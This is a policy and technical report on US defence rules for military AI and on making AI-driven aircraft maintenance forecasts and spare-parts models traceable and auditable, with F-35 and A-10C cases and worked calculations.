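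More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, but it is not legally binding. An official account on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, describes the declaration's scope as running "from the battlefield to the boardroom", with finance, payroll and personnel systems as examples. A scope that includes payroll surely also includes systems that calculate spare parts needs.

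Much of the declaration's wording on transparency comes almost directly from the 2020 US principle. The declaration says states should make sure that their defence personnel can see and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI. It also calls for training so that people who use or approve these systems understand their limits and are less prone to automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite having evidence that should have led them to reject it. A maintenance unit could satisfy the training provision by teaching mechanics when a forecast tends to be wrong, without changing the software.

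Together, these rules would help the engineer or auditor who investigates a bad forecast more than the mechanic who has to act on it. There is a practical case for writing them this way, because a useful-life rule, a neural network and a route planner need different kinds of explanation, and requiring one for every output could easily produce thousands of paragraphs that nobody reads. PANDA's evidence packages already give more than most of the rules require, but they depend on the developers' choices, and another supplier could leave them out without obviously breaking any of the American rules.

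### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior Defense Department leaders a six-page AI strategy that changed the department's priorities (Department of War, 2026). The strategy is a directive memorandum with deadlines and named officials. It aims for an "AI-first" force, and its attitude to risk is clearest in the sentence "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

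Hegseth's memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects", which range from testing new ways to fight with AI to building AI agents for office work. It directs the CDAO to track how fast each project deploys its systems and completes its operational cycles, and project leaders report every month. None of the seven specifically covers maintenance or supply, but each military department also had 30 days to nominate at least three further projects, which the CDAO ranks by speed and impact. A maintenance tool that a service nominates would therefore compete on speed with the other projects on the list.

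Future funding is to depend mainly on a system's usage and its effect on the mission. For predictive maintenance, the number of users would be a poor measure, since 800 people can log in to a system whose alerts are mostly false. A measure of mission impact could be much better if it included how many flagged parts turned out to be failing.

The memo also requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for users to get the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion in buying models. The rule is aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems that companies sell. PANDA's virtual sensors have no public release date, so the rule would not force anyone to replace them every month. It matters more for a language model that drafts supply plans or reads mechanics' notes. If a unit has tested one version of such a model on 500 old repair notes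 and documented its errors, those results may not apply to the new version that replaces it. Someone then has to repeat the tests within weeks or let the documentation go out of date.

The memo also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to run a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It lists testing, certification and security authorisations among the possible "blockers". The 2020 principles, the 2022 pathway and the CBM+ instruction are all department policy, so the board could in principle waive requirements based on them. The memo does not exempt safety-related maintenance software from these waivers. Some waivers would be harmless, such as skipping a second security review of software that another service has already approved.

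GAO reports that the department moved the CDAO under this under secretary in August 2025. The under secretary now supervises the office in charge of responsible AI and runs the board that can set aside its requirements.

The memo then redefines "responsible AI" in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models without supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI service contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the department's head of pricing and contracting policy sent acquisition leaders further guidance on "truth-seeking" and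 "ideological neutrality".

These tests have little to do with whether a maintainer can check a forecast. Objectivity in answering prompts is a meaningful standard for a chatbot, but its meaning is unclear for a model that predicts valve temperature. The memo's account of responsible AI omits traceability, and the memo mentions interpretable results only in describing an intelligence project on deterrence.

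Even so, some of its provisions would make systems easier to examine. The services must keep catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Programme managers must also obtain enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. If the Air Force had insisted on similar terms for the C-130J, its maintainers might have had more diagnostic detail than a "check engine" light.

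### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

Hegseth's memo does not mention the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) treated the omission as deliberate, but noted that the memo did not explicitly rescind the department's stated preference for human control over the use of force. The memo directs the CDAO to ensure that all existing AI policy "aligns" with the new strategy. This order implies that existing policies continue to exist, although it could justify rewriting them.

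The best evidence that the principles survive is that in October 2026, nine months after the January memo, GAO still defined responsible AI at the department as the approach that implements the 2020 principles. It treated the memo as the latest in a series of guidance documents. Officials told GAO that the CDAO's policy branch planned to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy. The department also accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify who does what on responsible AI and address the staff shortage, which it would be unlikely to do if it had abolished the policy. The principles had also survived an earlier overhaul in 2023, when, according to GAO, a new AI strategy from the CDAO replaced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy.

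The principles remain in force but have lost much of their support inside the department. In 2023 the division that promotes them had authority to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts. GAO thought the department unlikely to fill the rest. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not carried out either recommendation by 22 October.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinds President Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The 2020 principles predate the Biden memorandum by four years, so the rescission is unlikely to cover them. But all agencies in the field must now revise their policies to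 match the new memorandum and review them every year.

NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. Two of the 2020 principles, reliable and governable, have clear counterparts in this list, but a third, traceable, does not. A failure predictor would count as controllable if a commander could monitor its results and switch it off after a run of bad alerts, even if the commander never learned how it produced those alerts.

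One clause does help with traceability by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not quietly replace the model behind a parts forecast, so an investigator should at least be able to establish that the model changed. The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties, and orders standard AI testing methods within 120 days.

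Trump gave the Defense Department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. He set the same deadline for a separate policy on AI in national security systems. Logistics software may or may not count as a national security system. The statutory definition excludes routine business applications, such as logistics, but includes systems that handle classified information. The spares computation probably qualifies because units send their flying plans for it over a classified network. An unclassified maintenance forecast may instead come under M-25-21, the White House budget office's memo on ordinary government AI.

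### What Congress has added

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute, so the annual defence authorisation acts matter more. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text. The method must cover performance, documentation of how developers built the model, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles". A team led by the CDAO has until 1 June 2027 to write it, and the department must then assess every major AI system by the start of 2028.

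A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports either military operations or the department's other functions, and is connected to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. PANDA has more than 800 active users, so it meets the first criterion, and it probably meets the others because corrupted forecasts could ground aircraft or leave faulty parts in them. An application that one aircraft office provides to 200 engineers would fall below the user threshold, however dangerous its errors. The law also excludes systems still in research or testing, and Air Force officials described most of their maintenance AI that way in summer 2026.

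This law may not protect the 2020 principles, because it doesn't name them or use the word "traceable". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) takes the law's "ethical principles" to mean the department's own, which is the natural reading, as the department had only one set when Congress passed the act. But a future secretary could issue a different set and argue that complying with it was enough. The requirement to document a model's development is more secure because the statute states it separately from the principles.

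Other provisions of the 2026 act are less relevant to logistics. They require a security policy for all AI in the department, including protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. They also increase congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, as Lawfare explains. The House Armed Services Committee had proposed a pilot programme for data-enabled fleet maintenance, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of the enacted AI sections does not include one.

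The National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A House subcommittee's draft from May would write the 30-day target for new models into law, but only for central platforms that serve many parts of the department (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Under the draft, those platforms would also need a registry of each system's versions, performance and compliance.

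The same draft would require "auditability, traceability, and accountability" for AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including systems for operational planning. This requirement would not cover a forecast of pump failures. It might cover a plan for moving ammunition to support an attack, though that is open to dispute. The draft's proposed programme for reporting AI incidents would be more useful to maintainers, because it covers operating failures in any of the department's AI systems.

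The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December, was still a bill. One section covers carrying out GAO's recommendations on the technical data needed to sustain the F-35, which could matter more to its maintainers than any general principle of AI ethics.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Logistics? | Main requirement for understanding or checking AI |
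|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles, in force | US Defense Department | Yes | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit methods and data |
| 2022 pathway, in force | US Defense Department | Yes | Testing, monitoring, training |
| Directive 3000.09, revision ordered | US Defense Department | No, weapons only | Relevant staff can audit and explain technology and data |
| DoDI 4151.22 (2020) | US military departments | Yes, maintenance | Evidence and analysis behind maintenance tasks |
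| NATO principles (2021) | NATO and its members, politically | Yes | "Appropriately understandable" applications |
| JSP 936 (2024) | UK Ministry of Defence and suppliers | Yes | Relevant people understand systems and their outputs |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Endorsing states, not legally | Yes | Auditable methods and data, trained users |
| January 2026 memorandum | US Defense Department | Yes | Data catalogues and interface documentation; no explanation requirement |
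| NSPM-11 (2026) | US national security agencies | Yes | Monitoring, testing, approval of changes |
| 2026 act, section 1533 | US Defense Department | Yes, major systems | Documentation, testing, ethical compliance |
| 2027 act, May draft | Nobody yet | Partly | Version registry; traceability where AI influences force |

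## Tracing a recommendation back to its data

Suppose that on 3 March software flags a fuel pump on a tanker aircraft, and a mechanic replaces it. The depot that receives the old pump finds nothing wrong with it. In September an investigator wants to know why the software flagged it. The 2020 principles call for auditable data sources, but the investigator can examine the data behind the March flag only if someone kept it.

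### One alert, followed backwards

The investigator starts with the alert, which has a score of 8.6. The score is the average gap over the last three flights, in degrees Celsius, between the pump's measured temperature and the temperature a virtual sensor predicted from nearby readings.

To interpret a score, the investigator needs to know the alert threshold in use at the time. On 3 March the squadron was using version 4.2 of the model, which raised an alert at any score above 8. Version 4.1, in use until the end of February, had a threshold of 10, so a pump with the same score would have stayed in the aircraft a week earlier. To check the score itself, the investigator needs the saved model file as well as its version number.

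Before the model received any data, a separate program removed the readings taken on the ground from the raw sensor file, averaged the rest minute by minute, and filled a four-minute gap in one flight with the last good value. If a programmer has since changed how that program fills gaps, running the current version on March's file will produce different inputs from the ones the model used.

The processed values come from the sensor file and the maintenance entries. A hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, shows whether the sensor file is still the one from March, because changing a single reading changes the string. Maintenance entries are harder to preserve because clerks rightly correct them. A database that holds only the latest corrections would give the investigator entries that the model did not have on 3 March. In this case, the entries show that the pump had 1,150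 flying hours and that a mechanic fitted a new temperature sensor on 20 February.

Two people approved using the alert. An engineer released version 4.2 and its threshold for this type of aircraft, and a maintenance supervisor authorised removing this pump. If the investigation finds that the threshold was too low, the supervisor should not take the blame.

| Step back | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Alert | Tail number, part serial number, time, score, a copy of the screen the mechanic saw |
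| Model | Model file, version, threshold, dates in service, list of training data |
| Processed inputs | The values the model received, version of the processing code, readings dropped or filled in |
| Raw data | Sensor file and its hash, maintenance entries as they stood that day, later corrections with dates |
| Approval | Who released the model and on what test results, who authorised the removal, any reason for overruling an alert |

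The investigator can test the records by loading version 4.2 of the model, running it on the saved inputs and checking whether it produces 8.6 again. A difference in the third decimal place may come from using a different computer. A score of 7.4 would mean that something is missing from the records.

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) would require much of this traceability before military AI is fielded. Their proposed checks include version control, documented training data and continuous performance logging. They concede that such checks can become box-ticking. Keeping a log that nobody has ever tried to replay is a likely example.

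Air Force data systems make the early steps of the trail especially hard to record. RAND had to extract maintenance history for its spares model manually, using scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and the data then needed considerable cleaning. If an analyst picks the wrong date range from a menu, the mistake leaves no trace unless someone saves the query.

### Repairs under the wrong code

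Even a perfectly preserved entry may be wrong. Air Force mechanics describe each job in free text and also choose codes for it, including a five-character work unit code that identifies the system, subsystem and component they worked on. In *From description to code*, Anand and Keefer (2022) studied more than a million records from the C-17 transport, which contained 2,203 different work unit codes. Experts estimated that the coded fields were right only 60 per cent of the time. The free text was more accurate, but the systems that plan stock and staffing use only the codes.

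One wrong code can corrupt the maintenance records of two parts. Suppose a mechanic replaces a fuel pump but enters the code for a nearby valve. The database still lists the old pump, with 1,150 hours, so a useful-life rule will soon trigger a recommendation to replace the new one. The database also records a valve repair that never happened, which raises the forecast of demand for valves.

Carelessness causes some data-entry errors, but *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders* links many to a mismatch between the fixed categories and what technicians need to express. When no code covers a repair, such as tightening a bracket, the mechanic has to choose the closest available code. In the early 1980s, GAO was already telling the Air Force to make its maintenance data more accurate and complete.

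Software can help by working out the codes from the text. Anand and Keefer's system did so with an average accuracy of 93 per cent across five kinds of code. That figure is hard to reconcile with the experts' estimate, because the system apparently learned from codes that mechanics had entered, and the test records seem to have come from the same source. If 40 per cent of those codes were wrong at random, no system could agree with them 93 per cent of the time. Either the mechanics' errors follow patterns that the system has learned to repeat, or the codes are more accurate than the experts thought.

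Language models can also clean records. Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, tested them on vehicle maintenance logs with six types of error. The models handled generic cleaning well but had trouble with errors that required knowledge of the field. Keeping the mechanic's original words beside the cleaned entry is important for traceability. Otherwise an investigator can't tell a mechanic's mistake from one the software introduced.

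### Parts that never get to fail

When a mechanic replaces a working pump, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. Statisticians call such a lifetime censored. *RULSurv* (2024) explains that a censored record gives only a lower bound on the time to failure, and that leaving such records out can bias the estimate. Censored records are common in this field because failures are rare and, as *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes, many records end with the equipment still running.

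Suppose one of ten pumps fails at 400 flying hours and another at 800. Mechanics remove two working pumps at 600 hours because of alerts, and the other six at 1,000 hours on schedule. An analyst who averages only the observed failures gets a life of 600 hours, even though six of the ten pumps reached 1,000. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) describes how long-lived machines drop out of such a sample more often than short-lived ones, which leads the owner to replace machines too frequently.

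The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts each part for as long as somebody was watching it. At each failure time, the analyst divides the number of failures *d* by the number of parts *n* still in service just before, and multiplies the results together:

chance of surviving past time *t* = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over all failure times up to *t*

Ten pumps were in service at 400 hours and seven at 800, so the chance of lasting beyond 800 hours is (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/7), or about 77 per cent. The method can't estimate survival beyond 1,000 hours, because the schedule didn't allow any pump to fly that long.

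Kaplan-Meier also assumes that the pumps removed early would have lasted about as long as the ones left in. This is reasonable when every part is replaced on a fixed date regardless of its condition, as in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*. Predictive maintenance breaks this assumption by design, because it removes the parts that look worst. The service records don't show whether the two flagged pumps were about to fail. If both were, the true share lasting beyond 800 hours was 60 per cent. If both alerts were false and the pumps would have passed 800 hours, it was 80 per cent.

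Acting on a good forecast can therefore prevent the failure that the next model would have used as training data. If developers label the two flagged pumps "did not fail", they train the next version to treat the same warning signs as harmless. A depot can prevent this by taking the pumps apart and recording the wear it finds, which is why the missing supply code that the Inspector General reported in 2022 mattered for training later models.

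Losing data in crashes makes parts look better than they are. Leaving out censored lifetimes has the opposite effect, but the two errors shouldn't be expected to cancel out. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a maintenance model may learn survivor bias, because a catastrophic failure can destroy both the aircraft and its data. On the F-35, for example, a portable memory device stores maintenance data during the flight, and ground crew download it afterwards. If the aircraft never returns, its last and most informative readings may be missing from the training data unless investigators recover them. A fault that usually destroys the aircraft could then look rarer than one that usually lets it land.

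### The F-35's missing part records

Poor records cause problems in the daily use of ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. For certain parts, ALIS keeps an electronic record of their history and remaining life in hours. GAO cited an Inspector General's count of 263 spares that arrived at one location in June 2018, of which 213 had no electronic record. Mechanics could inspect and test those parts but couldn't tell how many hours each had flown.

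Mechanics can rebuild a part's missing record, but Lt. Gen. Eric Fick, who then ran the F-35 programme, told Congress that doing so takes significant time and makes human error more likely, according to ASDNews' *Defense Department Improves 'Ready for Issue' Rate for F-35* (2020). A rebuilt logbook can look as complete as an original. Unless it is labelled as a reconstruction, a later forecast will use a mechanic's best guess of 600 hours as a measurement.

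Users also kept their own records because they did not always trust the ones in ALIS. Those at one location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what the system should have captured. Some who used spreadsheets told GAO that they might overlook something critical. The spreadsheets also keep some records out of the official system, so an investigator may find an ALIS alert and a decision to fly but not the evidence that connected them.

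One location reported that its aircraft spent 9,262 hours on the ground in a year, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours, while requests for help with ALIS remained unresolved. It mainly blamed missing and inaccurate part records. Squadrons could not search one another's requests, so each had to wait for the contractor even if another base had already solved the same problem.

Records of ownership and payment also had gaps. In 2019, GAO found that the department lacked complete records of the F-35 parts it had bought, their locations and their costs. Military Times (2023) later reported that the programme had lost more than a million spares in five years, and that few of the losses led to a review of the cause. The department may also have overpaid Lockheed Martin by up to $10.6 million in connection with parts that lacked their electronic history, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35's $17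 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*.

In January 2020 the department announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). It planned to field ODIN by 2022, according to Defense News' *Congressional watchdog skeptical on new F-35 logistics system*. Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* later reported a delay. The change was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order for work on both systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). That work should finish by December. ODIN's hardware weighs about 140 pounds, while an ALIS server can weigh more than 800. The government is to write ODIN's software, which should give it more control.

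In April 2026 the department showed GAO that it now measures how well ODIN works and how it affects the fleet, and GAO closed its 2020 recommendations. The measures include how long certain maintenance tasks take. These are useful, but a fast system can still hold wrong records, and GAO's entries don't include a figure for how many part records are now correct. In June, GAO reported that the fleet's mission-capable rate had fallen from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Spare-parts shortages and reliance on contractors are among the causes, so the fall can't be blamed on ALIS alone.

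Some events never enter the system. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. ALIS can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. The reliability figures therefore make the mission systems look more stable than they are. A model trained on those figures would also overestimate stability, and an investigator who traced its forecast back to the database would miss the error because the entries that were there would all be in order.

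### Sources of truth and false data

Brig. Gen. Ottati of the Air Force has been raising this problem with companies that sell AI. "What are their data sources, what are their sources of truth?" he said in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop. A source of truth is the record that an organisation agrees to rely on when two records disagree. A vendor could answer by naming the databases, the date of each extract, the share of records it discarded and the person who settles conflicts between records.

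Ottati also wants to know how vendors will deal with poor data. This question is harder, because giving a database official status determines which record is used but doesn't correct errors in it. On the C-17, stock planning used the coded fields as its source of truth, while the more accurate account of the repair went unread in the text box.

An enemy could also falsify data. Gen. Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, warned in September that adversaries may use AI to manipulate algorithms and push logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Lawrence (2026), in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, reports that the command is building a secure, authoritative data layer in response. Reed gave no example of such an attack on a supply system, but someone who added 40 false requests for tyres at one base,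 for example, could draw tyres away from another.

Data poisoning may not require many false items. Wood and colleagues cite research in which 250 were enough to compromise a language model. The risk is greatest for models trained on text from the public internet, where anyone can plant a document. A failure model trained only on data from the Air Force's own flights is harder to poison, but a language model that reads the repair notes was probably first trained on public text.

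Hashes and access logs reveal changes made to a file after it was recorded, but a false reading from a tampered sensor gets a valid hash, and so does a false entry by a clerk with a real password. Catching those requires comparing the record with something outside it, such as the number of tyres on the shelf. A good trail helps most after the false data is discovered, because investigators can find every model and order that used it.

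### When the supplier holds the evidence

A company's control over a system can also keep the military from tracing a recommendation back to its data. ALIS sends all F-35 data through one central computer unit, which Lockheed Martin owned when GAO examined the system in 2020. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called it a "serious mistake" to have let the company own the aircraft's technical baseline, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2023. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*, Masiello (2026) told senators in June that the F-35 programme was modernising its logistics systems to "enable audit" and increase government control. This goal suggests that the systems were not yet easy to audit.

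Other programmes have similar trouble. In September 2025, GAO found that programme staff did not always plan properly for the data rights they needed and struggled to review what contractors delivered. As of March 2025, the department did not even own an illustrated parts breakdown of the F-35, according to The Maritime Executive. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) concluded that the Air Force had no reasonable assurance of having obtained the rights it intended, MeriTalk reported. The Marine Corps' second-in-command has also told Congress that contractors' limits on repair data cause "significant" problems, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026).

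Most of these disputes concern manuals and drawings. Model files and training data are newer and at least as valuable to a supplier, so the department will probably find them harder to get. Companies have legitimate interests to protect, and *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) contrasts the military's wish for technical data with industry's fear of losing revenue and control of its designs. For the pump investigation, though, the Air Force may not need to own the model. A contract could require the supplier to keep every version it has fielded and to rerun any alert on request, with a government engineer watching. The investigator could then confirm the 8.6 while the company kept control of its design. This would be less helpful to someone trying to work out why the model predicted a lower temperature.

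Frequent updates make a recommendation hard to trace to its data even when everyone cooperates. RAND argues that regular retraining would help a spares model adapt to wartime, but Browne and Bailey point out that a system that was ready when a unit received it can become unready after retraining. Each new version also needs its own file, threshold, test results and approval. The January memorandum's 30-day target for frontier models would add to this work for units that use them. If the supplier withdraws an old model, nobody can rerun the alerts it produced.

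Recording only a version's name may not identify the exact software in use. The F-35's flight software is an example, though it is not a forecasting model. DOT&E counts at least thirteen iterations of version 30R08, where the programme had planned three. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08 in fiscal year 2025, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A maintenance log that recorded only "30R08" would not show which iteration was running when a function failed.

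### A complete trail to a wrong answer

In the pump case, the hashes match, the supplier has kept version 4.2, the rerun gives 8.6, and the approvals are in order. None of this changes the depot's finding that the pump was sound, because a rerun repeats the original calculation, including any mistake in it.

The maintenance entry shows that a mechanic fitted the temperature sensor on 20 February, so the investigator has a technician test it against a reference thermometer. The sensor reads nine degrees too high. Subtracting nine from the measured temperatures changes the gap from 8.6 to −0.4, well below the threshold, so the alert was wrong. The investigator could not have established this from the maintenance entry alone.

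The investigator can now trace forwards to find other aircraft with sensors from the same batch and any alerts those sensors triggered. Developers also need to keep these sensors' readings out of the next model's training data. Otherwise version 4.3 may learn that a healthy pump runs nine degrees hotter than it does, and fail to flag one that is overheating.

F-35 squadrons had the reverse problem, where the parts were sound but their records were missing. If the missing record is the only count of a part's flight hours, inspecting the part may not be enough, and the safe choice may be to replace it even if it has years of life left.

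## Spare-parts models whose reasoning can be read

A supply planner who can read a model's calculation can challenge it before the squadron leaves with the wrong parts. The US Air Force has had a readable method for choosing spares since the 1970s, when the Logistics Management Institute (LMI) created the Aircraft Sustainability Model (ASM). According to *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance*, LMI designed it to choose parts for war reserve spares kits, the predecessors of today's readiness spares packages.

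ASM selects the mix of parts intended to keep the most aircraft flyable for a given budget. Traditional methods set a stock level for each part separately, without comparing the benefit of spending the same money on other parts. *Aircraft Sustainability Model (ASM®) Sparing Model*, from the model's developer, LMI, reports a typical saving over those methods of 20 to 30 per cent of the spares inventory.

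### From expected failures to a shopping list

A diagram in Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) divides the calculation into four steps: forecast the failures, work out how many parts requests will go unfilled, convert that number into aircraft availability, and rank the possible purchases. Textbook formulas for these steps are short enough to work through by hand.

A hypothetical squadron of 12 aircraft will fly 600 hours in 30 days without resupply. Part A costs $50,000 and fails about once every 300 flying hours, so the planner expects 2 failures. Part B costs $20,000 and fails about once every 1,200 hours, so the planner expects 0.5 failures. Every aircraft has one of each part and can't fly without both.

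The failure forecast uses a Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate. If λ is the expected number of failures, the chance of exactly *k* failures is

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

For part A, with λ = 2, the chance of no failures is 13.5 per cent. The chances of exactly one and exactly two failures are each 27.1 per cent, the chance of three is 18.0 per cent, and the chance of four or more is 14.3 per cent.

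A backorder is a request for a part that the kit can't fill. With *s* spares in the kit, the expected number of backorders is

EBO(*s*) = sum of (*k* − *s*) × P(*k*) over every *k* greater than *s*

With no spares, every failure of part A becomes a backorder, so EBO is 2. The first spare is useful if at least one part fails, which has an 86.5 per cent chance, so it cuts EBO by 0.865, from 2 to 1.135. The second is useful only if at least two fail (59.4 per cent), and brings EBO down to 0.541. A third brings it to 0.218, with each extra spare reducing EBO by less than the one before.

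Availability, as LMI defines it, is the probability that a system is not out of action for lack of a spare. It is narrower than the mission-capable rate because it ignores aircraft that are waiting for a mechanic. For *N* aircraft and two parts,

availability = (1 − EBO_A ÷ *N*) × (1 − EBO_B ÷ *N*)

With an empty kit, this is (1 − 2/12) × (1 − 0.5/12), or 79.9 per cent. This figure is for the end of the 30 days, when all the failures have accumulated.

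In the last step, the model scores each possible purchase by its benefit divided by its cost. Because the availability formula multiplies the parts together, the usual measure of benefit is the rise in the natural logarithm of availability:

score = (ln new availability − ln old availability) ÷ cost

The model buys the part with the highest score, recalculates and repeats.

| Purchase | Total spent | Score per $1 million | Expected backorders, A | Expected backorders, B | Availability |
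|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | – | 2.00 | 0.50 | 79.9% |
| B | $20,000 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 82.6% |
| A | $70,000 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.11 | 89.7% |
| A | $120,000 | 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 94.6% |
| A | $170,000 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 97.3% |

For $170,000, the squadron can expect about two more flyable aircraft at the end of the month. If asked why the kit includes only three As, the planner can answer that a fourth would cost another $50,000 and add just over one percentage point.

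### What a planner can dispute

The easiest number to challenge is the 600 flying hours. If the commander now wants 900, staff can work out without contacting the software's developer that the expected failures rise to 3 and 0.75, and that the same kit gives an availability of about 93 per cent.

The price of a part may also be out of date. If B costs $25,000, its score falls to 1.35 and the first A moves ahead of it. The squadron still gets the same four parts, so this error would matter only if the money ran out early. An error in the stock figures would matter more. The destination may already have a kit, as in the Air Combat Command handbook's example. If the kit holds one A, the planner enters that part as existing stock, and the list becomes B, A, A for $120,000.

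Maintainers can question the assumption that every missing part grounds another aircraft. When mechanics take working parts from one grounded aircraft to repair the others, fewer aircraft are left with missing parts. With unlimited swapping, availability with the empty kit would be about 82 per cent instead of 80. If an aircraft can fly its assigned mission without part B, the planner can leave B off the list.

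The ranking rule is also open to argument. If gains are measured in plain percentage points per dollar, the first A narrowly beats B, although the $170,000 kit is again the same. The rule has a more serious weakness at a budget of $50,000. A planner who starts at the top of the list buys a B, which leaves too little money for an A, and a second B brings availability to only 83 per cent. Buying one A instead gives 87 per cent. LMI says the process guarantees the best possible availability for the money spent, which is true at the totals in the table but not at every budget in between. A planner who can see the list can spot this quickly.

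A real kit has far more than two lines, and nobody will check them all, but a planner can pick out any line that looks wrong and trace it to the failure rate, price and flying plan behind it.

### RAND's test on the A-10C

A planner can check every step of a model's reasoning and still pack the wrong kit if the failure forecast is poor. RAND compared forecasts from the Air Force's existing software with historical data for the A-10C attack aircraft, then built several machine-learning models and tested them on the same data.

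The existing process, which relies on an assumed probability distribution, made poor predictions for many parts. The AI model predicted better and was much more cost-effective as a result. But when the researchers updated the existing process with data, its performance came quite close to the AI model's. RAND's summary gives no figures for these differences, so it doesn't show how much the remaining gap would cost a squadron.

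For explainability, the updated forecast is the more interesting result, because a planner can follow an update. In one textbook method, the analyst treats the official failure rate as if it came from a certain amount of flying, then adds the new experience:

new rate = (assumed failures + observed failures) ÷ (assumed hours + observed hours)

Suppose the analyst gives part A's official rate of one failure per 300 hours the weight of 3,000 flying hours, or 10 failures. In the next 3,000 hours, the fleet records 20 failures. The new rate is 30 ÷ 6,000, or one failure per 200 hours, so the forecast for a 600-hour month rises from 2 failures to 3. A planner who thinks the official rate is out of date can give it less weight and see how the kit changes.

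A Poisson distribution can have the right mean but the wrong shape. Its variance always equals its mean, so the ratio of variance to mean is 1. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) reports a median ratio of about 2 for a sample of parts from a commercial logistics contract. Some of the extra variance may come from customers ordering in batches, but failures also cluster, for example when a manufacturer ships a bad lot or a squadron moves to a dusty airfield.

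If part A still averages 2 failures but has a variance of 4, the negative binomial distribution, a common alternative to the Poisson, gives 0.44 expected backorders with three spares, twice the Poisson figure. Availability falls from 97.3 to 95.5 per cent, and a fourth spare A brings it back to 97. In this case, an error in the distribution's shape matters less than an error in the average, since a true average of 3 failures would lower availability to 93.6 per cent. RAND's result suggests the same but doesn't prove it. If new data fixed most of the problem, the old failure rates probably contributed more to it than the formula did. On retail sales data, *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) even reports lower inventory costs for the Poisson forecast than for the negative binomial at all four cost settings.

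RAND recommended that the Air Force experiment with AI for the failure forecast, part by part and aircraft by aircraft, and leave the rest of the spares calculation unchanged. Splitting the failure records among all the depots and bases that ASM covers would leave too few at each one for an algorithm to learn from. Under RAND's proposal, a planner could still dispute the price, the existing stock and the ranking, but would have to take the expected number of failures on trust.

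Rare failures are also a problem for the AI model, and wartime, for which data are scarce, may bring more of them. For parts that rarely fail, RAND suggested training the model to prefer predictions that are too high, falling back on a Poisson forecast, or predicting the time to failure instead of the number of failures. The fallback is slightly odd because the old process did badly on many parts, but a forecast that is wrong but cautious may be acceptable for a cheap part that can ground an aircraft.

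### Other tests on military spares

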